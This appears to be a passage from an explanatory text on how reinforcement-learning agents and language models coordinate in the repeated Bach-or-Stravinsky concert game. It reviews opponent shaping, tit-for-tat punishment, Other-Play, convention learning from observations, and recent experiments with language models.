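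Later methods for *opponent shaping*, which means influencing how a partner learns, rely less on predicting a single step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes methods that learn from experience how an agent's behaviour changes its partner's updates. Another recent method, Advantage Alignment, makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit its partner when the agent's own results so far have been better than expected, and less likely when they have been worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that this method can handle more than two agents, and agents that see only part of the world. In a repeated concert game, such a rule might encourage a player who has just heard their favourite to give way next time. But it can only shape a partner that is still learning, and the companies' agents have stopped learning.

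### Punishing a partner who cheats

The second method is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. It extends tit-for-tat to games where cooperating takes a long sequence of actions:

1. In training, the agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish one.
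2. During play, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each step, it estimates how much its partner gained by doing what it did instead of cooperating, and adds this to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than the partner gained. It then returns to cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies are compatible and divide the rewards in the same way. They say that dropping this assumption adds a coordination problem, which they leave aside. Bach or Stravinsky violates the assumption. It is cooperative for both players to choose Bach or for both to choose Stravinsky, but if each player follows a different one of these conventions, their choices don't match.

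Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policy maximise any chosen welfare function and replaced the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's reward. They used the utilitarian function and an *inequity-averse* one, which subtracts a penalty when the players' recent rewards differ.

### From self-play to cross-play

The working draft reports payoffs for the repeated asymmetric game from 40 training runs of each kind. With LOLA, the Bach fan averaged 2.69 in self-play and the Stravinsky fan 1.34. In cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, they averaged 1.30 and 0.70, close to the 1.33 and 0.67 they would get at the game's mixed equilibrium.

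Most of the LOLA pairs had learned either to always meet at Bach, to always meet at Stravinsky or to alternate. These are the three outcomes that are best under the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions. Nobody had told the agents which principle to follow, so each run arrived at its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different LOLA runs all cooperated with each other.

With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the researchers chose the principle:

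| Principles the agents trained on | Trained together? | Bach fan | Stravinsky fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | Yes | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian | No | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse | No | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents that agreed on a principle did almost as well as agents trained together, while those that disagreed did as badly as the game allows. A Stravinsky fan who goes to Stravinsky while the Bach fan is at Bach gets 0 instead of 1, so it gains nothing by departing from the Bach fan's plan. The running total of such gains therefore never reaches the threshold that triggers punishment, and each agent carries on with its own idea of cooperation.

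The published results somewhat overstate how well agents with the same principle coordinate, because the researchers discarded the runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to meet at Stravinsky instead of Bach. A company can't count on its counterpart to discard such runs.

Stastny and colleagues also built a harder version, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each agent can collect disagreement coins of its own colour alone. Taking only cooperation coins gives the highest total, while a fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged agent take some disagreement coins without being punished. When agents followed different principles, they failed to coordinate and also triggered punishment, because an agent using approximate Markov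 tit-for-tat treated some attempts at fairness as cheating.

### Agents that can change their minds

A *norm-adaptive* policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues gave their tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only after ruling out a disagreement over welfare functions.

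In the asymmetric concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only if their sets of principles had nothing in common. In the coin game, a score of 1 means that a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the principles. A utilitarian agent in the first role and an inequity-averse partner scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 if only the partner became flexible, and to 0.91 if the first agent did, whether or not the partner was flexible too.

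When the inflexible principles were swapped, so that the first agent was inequity-averse and the second utilitarian, the score was 0.92, probably because each agent then held the principle that favoured its partner. Two overly generous agents can still collect coins, whereas two concert-goers who both give way end up at different concerts.

### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts either principle will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The working draft illustrates this with a simple protocol for the asymmetric game. Before play, each agent announces the principles it will accept. If the lists overlap, the agents pick one from the overlap at random, and if not, each follows its own favourite. The payoffs for insisting on one's favourite principle and for accepting both are:

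| | Stravinsky fan insists | Stravinsky fan accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Bach fan accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. If both are flexible, either could gain by becoming stubborn, so mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium.

Chicken is still an improvement on the original game. In its mixed equilibrium, each player insists one time in three, so they fail to coordinate one time in nine, compared with five times in nine in the original game's mixed equilibrium. Their expected payoffs, 2.67 and 1.33, are twice as high. Pure coordination poses no such dilemma. An agent that announces it will accept either option never does worse than one that insists, because it doesn't mind which option its partner gets.

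Stastny and colleagues also prove that no design can remove the trade-off entirely, because a policy that does better with stubborn strangers gives its ordinary partners a reason to be stubborn. Suppose the Bach fan's policy belongs to an equilibrium where both always meet at Bach, and the Stravinsky fan's belongs to one where both always meet at Stravinsky. Against that Stravinsky fan, the Bach fan can't average more than 2, the payoff from conforming. If it could, perhaps because the Stravinsky fan eventually follows a stubborn partner to Bach, then a Bach fan would gain by being stubborn even when both had settled on Stravinsky, so always meeting there would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the Stravinsky fan can't average more than 1.

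The working draft suggests that the companies could agree on a principle before they train anything, an option the proof leaves out. According to the draft, this should be easy in a toy game, but full agreement will probably be unmanageable for complex systems.

### Learning from a few observations

A newcomer to an established group has an easier problem, because it can watch the group first. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a small sample of the group's behaviour to training. The agent still trains by self-play in a simulation, but it also gets credit for matching what group members did in the observed situations. Roughly, it maximises

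reward + λ × (log-probability that its policy gives to the observed actions),

where λ sets the weight of the observations.

In a traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid to reach their goals and lose points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to get a new agent to drive on the same side as its group. That was far too little data to learn driving by imitation, but the agent learned to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to identify the convention.

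In a second game, a speaker uses any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. That allows 6,840 languages (20 × 19 × 18), and a modest number of observations again helped newcomers learn the right one. In a Stag Hunt, ordinary training never produced a pair that hunted together. Agents that had seen samples from hunters often learned to hunt, so observations can lead training to a convention it would hardly ever reach without them.

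Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simpler learning process. In games like the concert game, where a convention becomes more attractive the more closely one's partner follows it, starting from observed actions can enlarge the convention's basin of attraction and never shrinks it. A Stravinsky fan about to join a group that always goes to Bach would learn from a few samples to choose Bach too, and would get 2 instead of 0.

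This works because the newcomer does all the adapting. If the first company's agents meet at Bach, the second's meet at Stravinsky, and each company retrains on samples of the other's behaviour, they will swap conventions and still fail to meet. If only one retrains, it gives up its favourite, so each company would rather publish its samples and let the other adapt. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave such conflicting incentives to future work. Their agents also respond only to what they currently observe. Unless they can observe which concert the group attended last, an agent that watches a group take turns will see Bach half the time and learn to choose at random with equal odds.

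### Ignoring arbitrary labels

Even with nothing to observe, two strangers can avoid conventions that the other could not guess. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two players who pull the same lever get 1 each if it is one of nine levers, and 0.9 each if it is the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers, then fail with partners who chose another. Without a way to tell those nine apart, strangers who pick among them match one time in nine and average 0.11. They do much better if both pull the tenth lever and get 0.9.

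Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, finds this answer by randomly relabelling the game for each partner during training. It uses only relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the better levers. An agent then can't benefit from a private habit like "always pull the third lever", because which lever is third for its partner keeps changing.

In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the card colours, which raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Agents that also had to predict which of their cards they could play scored 22.07. With the prediction task but without the shuffling, agents scored 17.65, so the shuffling accounted for only part of the improvement. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

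Other-Play suits pure coordination games because all players get the same reward, and the labels that lead them to miscoordinate don't affect it. In the concert game, swapping "Bach" and "Stravinsky" changes who gets 3 and who gets 2, so Other-Play doesn't allow the swap unless the players also switch roles.

If we extend the method to allow that double swap, both players must insist on their favourite with the same probability *s*, and each expects a payoff of 5*s*(1 − *s*). The best choice of *s* is one half, which gives 1.25, but this is the private coin again, which is unstable. In the asymmetric game even the double swap changes the payoffs, so there is nothing to relabel and the method becomes ordinary self-play. If both concert-goers also liked the same film, Other-Play could direct them to that compromise, as it directs players to the odd lever.

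In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues show that even with shared rewards, Other-Play can have several best policies that don't work together, and that separate runs may choose different ones. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal in their formal version of the problem. But researchers in the field had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal version doesn't capture the intended problem.

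### Recent progress with strangers

Researchers call coordinating with a new partner without further training *zero-shot coordination*. Some recent methods give the agents more information. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents read where their partner's attention is and use it to converge on a choice. Two concert-goers could do the same, but if each looks at their own favourite, the signals conflict, as simultaneous messages do. Other methods train an agent with a varied population of partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) finds that agents trained by two such methods depend on the procedure that produced their partners.

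The largest advance has come from general-purpose language models that write policies as computer code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model a description of a game and two hours to write, test and revise a program that would coordinate with strangers. The models could test their programs only in self-play. One kitchen in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, requires partners to form a convention as they play. In that kitchen, Other-Play agents scored 175 in self-play and −11 in cross-play, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 in self-play and 218 in cross-play. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together.

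Both the instructions and the models' ability mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. They were better at exploiting specialised conventions when nothing in the task discouraged it.

All the games in these tests give both players the same reward. The successful programs signal a convention, notice when a partner departs from it, and switch to another. In the concert game, a program that switches readily would do well with strangers, but it would end up at its less preferred concert when paired with a program that never switches from its own favourite.

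Chirra and colleagues also tried giving the models a written convention. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points when paired with a bot that follows a set of human conventions. The average rose to 20.25 after the model had read a description of those conventions. Two companies could similarly give their concert-goers a written rule to take turns, starting with Bach. The companies would still have to agree on the rule, but in the symmetric game they would disagree only about who hears their favourite first.

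## How do language models play it?

A language model already has a trained policy when the concert game begins. It has learned from a very large amount of text, probably including game theory textbooks and stories about couples deciding how to spend an evening. The learners described so far started with random or blank settings and changed them as they played, but a language model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed throughout a game. After each round, a program adds a line of text such as "you chose Bach and the other player chose Stravinsky", and the model reads the whole history before choosing again.

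Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a growing role for this kind of learning, which happens when someone queries a model rather than during training. A language model can change its choice after reading one line, while a Q-learner with a low learning rate may need several rounds to correct a stored value. The language model can also take turns, because the history shows whose turn it was. But it carries nothing over from one partner to the next unless somebody copies the text across.

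### Predicting a partner without joining in

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play ten rounds of the game. A match paid 10 to one player and 7 to the other, and a mismatch paid nothing. The rules stated the payoffs and the number of rounds. The models played each other and simple programs. Two programs each repeated one option every round, and a third started with the model's favourite and then alternated, as many human pairs do.

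GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round against the alternating program, so it matched the program's choice in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Joining the alternation would have earned it 85. It behaved the same way when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the options, the order of the options, the units of reward or the cover story. When they changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that one every time.

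When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. They then asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call *social chain-of-thought*, and it began alternating in round 5. The table shows the results when GPT-4 preferred football and its partner preferred ballet.

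| GPT-4's play against the alternating program | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses without predicting | 5 | 50 |
| Predicts, then chooses | 8 | 71 |
| Joins the alternation from the start | 10 | 85 |

Predicting first did not help in both roles. When GPT-4 preferred ballet, it lowered the rate of matching with the alternating program from 50 per cent to 30. As the football fan, GPT-4 gave way in six rounds out of ten to a program that always chose ballet, but as the ballet fan it never gave way to one that always chose football. Every rate in the paper's grid of pairings is a multiple of 10 per cent, so each probably comes from a single ten-round game.

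The experiment with people is stronger evidence that predicting helps. Akata and colleagues told 195 participants that they would play against either a person or an artificial agent, but all of them played against GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own, people coordinated with it more often, earned more, and were more likely to think it was human. The same people also played the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-4's predicting first hardly changed their scores.

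### What newer models do

The models in that study, including GPT-4 from 2023, are long out of date. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from seven developers. The 38 games include two versions of the concert game, again with payoffs of 10 and 7. The second version swaps which option favours which player, so a model that picks the same option regardless of who benefits won't look generous in both. The models' partners include a program that alternates between the two options.

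In the coordination games as a group, the models matched in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds. Affonso contrasts this fairly narrow range with the models' cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which ran from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

The combined rate does not show whether newer models have learned to take turns. It covers six games, including the Stag Hunt and *matching pennies*, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, and it does not distinguish pairs that alternate from pairs that always meet at Bach. The strongest models played each programmed partner only once per game, so there is only one ten-round test of alternation for each version of the concert game.

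Some slightly older models did settle on one player's favourite. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families played 50 rounds, with payoffs of 2 and 1 for a match. When the prompt asked for a one-word answer, three of the four models, playing against copies of themselves, met in almost every round at the opera, which was player A's favourite. Player B went there even though its instructions made clear that football would pay it more. When the prompt asked the models to reason first, player B chose football more often, and the pairs generally matched less often.

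Player B may have been deferring to player A, or both players may have been choosing the opera because it was listed first. Swapping the payoffs, as Affonso does, would help separate these explanations.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did much worse in one test. With randomness switched off, two copies alternated out of step. Whenever one chose the opera, the other chose the football, so they earned nothing in all 50 rounds. The copies saw mirror images of the same game and made mirror-image choices, and without randomness they could not break the pattern. Arifovic and Ledyard's simulated learners had similar trouble when both players started with the idea of alternating.

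Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far each pair was from equilibrium by comparing how often each player chose each option with the frequencies in the nearest equilibrium. The pair that never met scored 0.33. A pair that took turns perfectly would get the same score, because each player would still choose each option half the time. However, the pair would earn an average of 1.5 per player in each round.

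### Playing once against a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds with no history or messages, and told each model that the other player was running the same model. They scored each pair's total earnings on a scale where −1 is the lowest possible total, 0 is the total in the mixed equilibrium, and 1 is the highest possible total.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the concert game. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, those scores would mean matching 72 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the mixed equilibrium. The small open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, equivalent to matching about 6 per cent of the time. These conversions are rough because the tests used various payoffs and up to five options.

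Two copies of a model that reason alike can beat the mixed equilibrium if they think of their options as A and B, because they match when both decide to choose A. If they think in terms of "my favourite" instead, they can't decide which of them gives way, and they fail to match when both choose their favourite. Whether reasoning alike helps the copies therefore depends on how they describe the options, even though the payoffs are the same.

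Results from other games fit this explanation. Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of a model tended to do well when they needed to choose the same action, but several of the open models did very badly when they needed to choose different ones. Among those open models, larger ones did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

A model could score high without reasoning about its copy. The researchers rotated the labels on the actions so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. But if both copies saw the options in the same order, a habit of choosing the first one would still produce a match every time. This habit would work as a focal point between copies, but might fail in cross-play with a model that has a different habit.

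### Talking first

Crawford expected people to coordinate much better if they could use ordinary language instead of just naming an action. But being able to write freely helped language models little in one test. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with payoffs of 10 and 7. In half the conditions, each agent sent a message before every choice. The researchers also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

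Without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents almost always failed to coordinate at first but improved to moderate coordination over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and stayed below that level. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, Llama pairs earned at least as much with messages as without, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly better without them.

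People matched more often when both spoke, even though they could only name a concert. The models had much more room to negotiate, since their messages in the ten-round games averaged several hundred characters, enough to propose a schedule of turns and explain it. Buscemi and colleagues measured the length of the messages and counted common words, but did not analyze what the agents proposed. The agents may have argued for different concerts, or made agreements and then broken them.

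The evidence that talking does harm is weak. Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, and they describe the results for this game as unstable, with wide margins of error. Instructing some agents to be selfish also made agreement harder. A fairer comparison with the human experiments would give the agents no personality and let only one of them speak, because people did best when only one player could speak.

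### Conventions in a population of models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies whether a population of language models can reach a convention without central direction. The agents met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list. Both gained if the names matched and lost if they did not. Each agent could see only its own recent encounters, but the whole population came to use one name. Affonso likens such conventions to human norms.

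Ashery and colleagues also found *collective bias*, in which populations favoured some names over others even when individual agents showed no preference. Suppose, for example, that every agent is equally likely to choose A or B in its first round, but that after a mismatch, an agent that chose A switches 50 per cent of the time and an agent that chose B switches 60 per cent of the time. Each mismatch then adds 0.1 supporters of A on average, so the population drifts towards A. Testing agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not reveal this bias.

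Every name gave both partners the same reward, so the agents had no conflicting tastes. This makes the task a pure coordination game, where collective bias affects which name becomes the convention but leaves nobody worse off. In a population of Bach fans and Stravinsky fans, the same kind of bias would determine which group got its favourite.

Ashery and colleagues also showed that a minority of agents committed to another name could overturn an established convention once the minority was large enough. The other agents lost nothing by switching names, apart from some mismatches during the change. Bach fans who switched to Stravinsky would permanently give up part of their reward, so they would have more reason to hold out. But a committed group of Stravinsky fans would have the support of the other Stravinsky fans.

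### Testing models on a famous game

The concert game appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and recall a standard answer. Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J to avoid this kind of contamination, as they explain in the 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. The neutral letters hide the story, but a model could still recognise the payoffs of 10 and 7, which Buscemi and colleagues and Affonso also use. Affonso follows the format of the original prompts as well. The preprint reported that GPT-4 failed to alternate, so newer models may have been trained on both the test and this criticism.

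Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested how much familiar wording matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated in every round. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made little difference, but replacing the action words with "Circle" and "Square" lowered cooperation to between 36 and 52 per cent. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time in the named game. When it saw the same payoffs and action words without the game's name, and with randomness switched off, it cooperated every time.

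The researchers then generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. The most successful model, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them. Llama-3-70B, which had coordinated with its copy on the opera in the concert game, came close in none. These figures may understate how well the models coordinated, because the measure counts perfect turn-taking as a departure from equilibrium. The wording tests covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they don't show how the same models would play a reworded concert game.

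A model that has seen the game in training may repeat an answer from its training data, which is misleading if the test is meant to show whether it can work out a convention from the payoffs. When the test is only whether two models will choose the same concert, shared training data is a legitimate way for them to succeed. Schelling's students likewise drew on shared knowledge of New York, and people in laboratory experiments seem to arrive already familiar with the idea of taking turns.

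It is harder to know whether a model would coordinate in a dispute that doesn't look like the textbook game, such as two merging firms choosing a computer system. To test this, researchers could put new payoffs into an unfamiliar story, swap the roles, and use a partner that follows a less common pattern, such as two rounds at Bach followed by one at Stravinsky. A model that had only memorised "take turns" would switch every round and match this partner half the time, while one that based its choices on earlier rounds could match almost every time once it had seen the pattern repeat.
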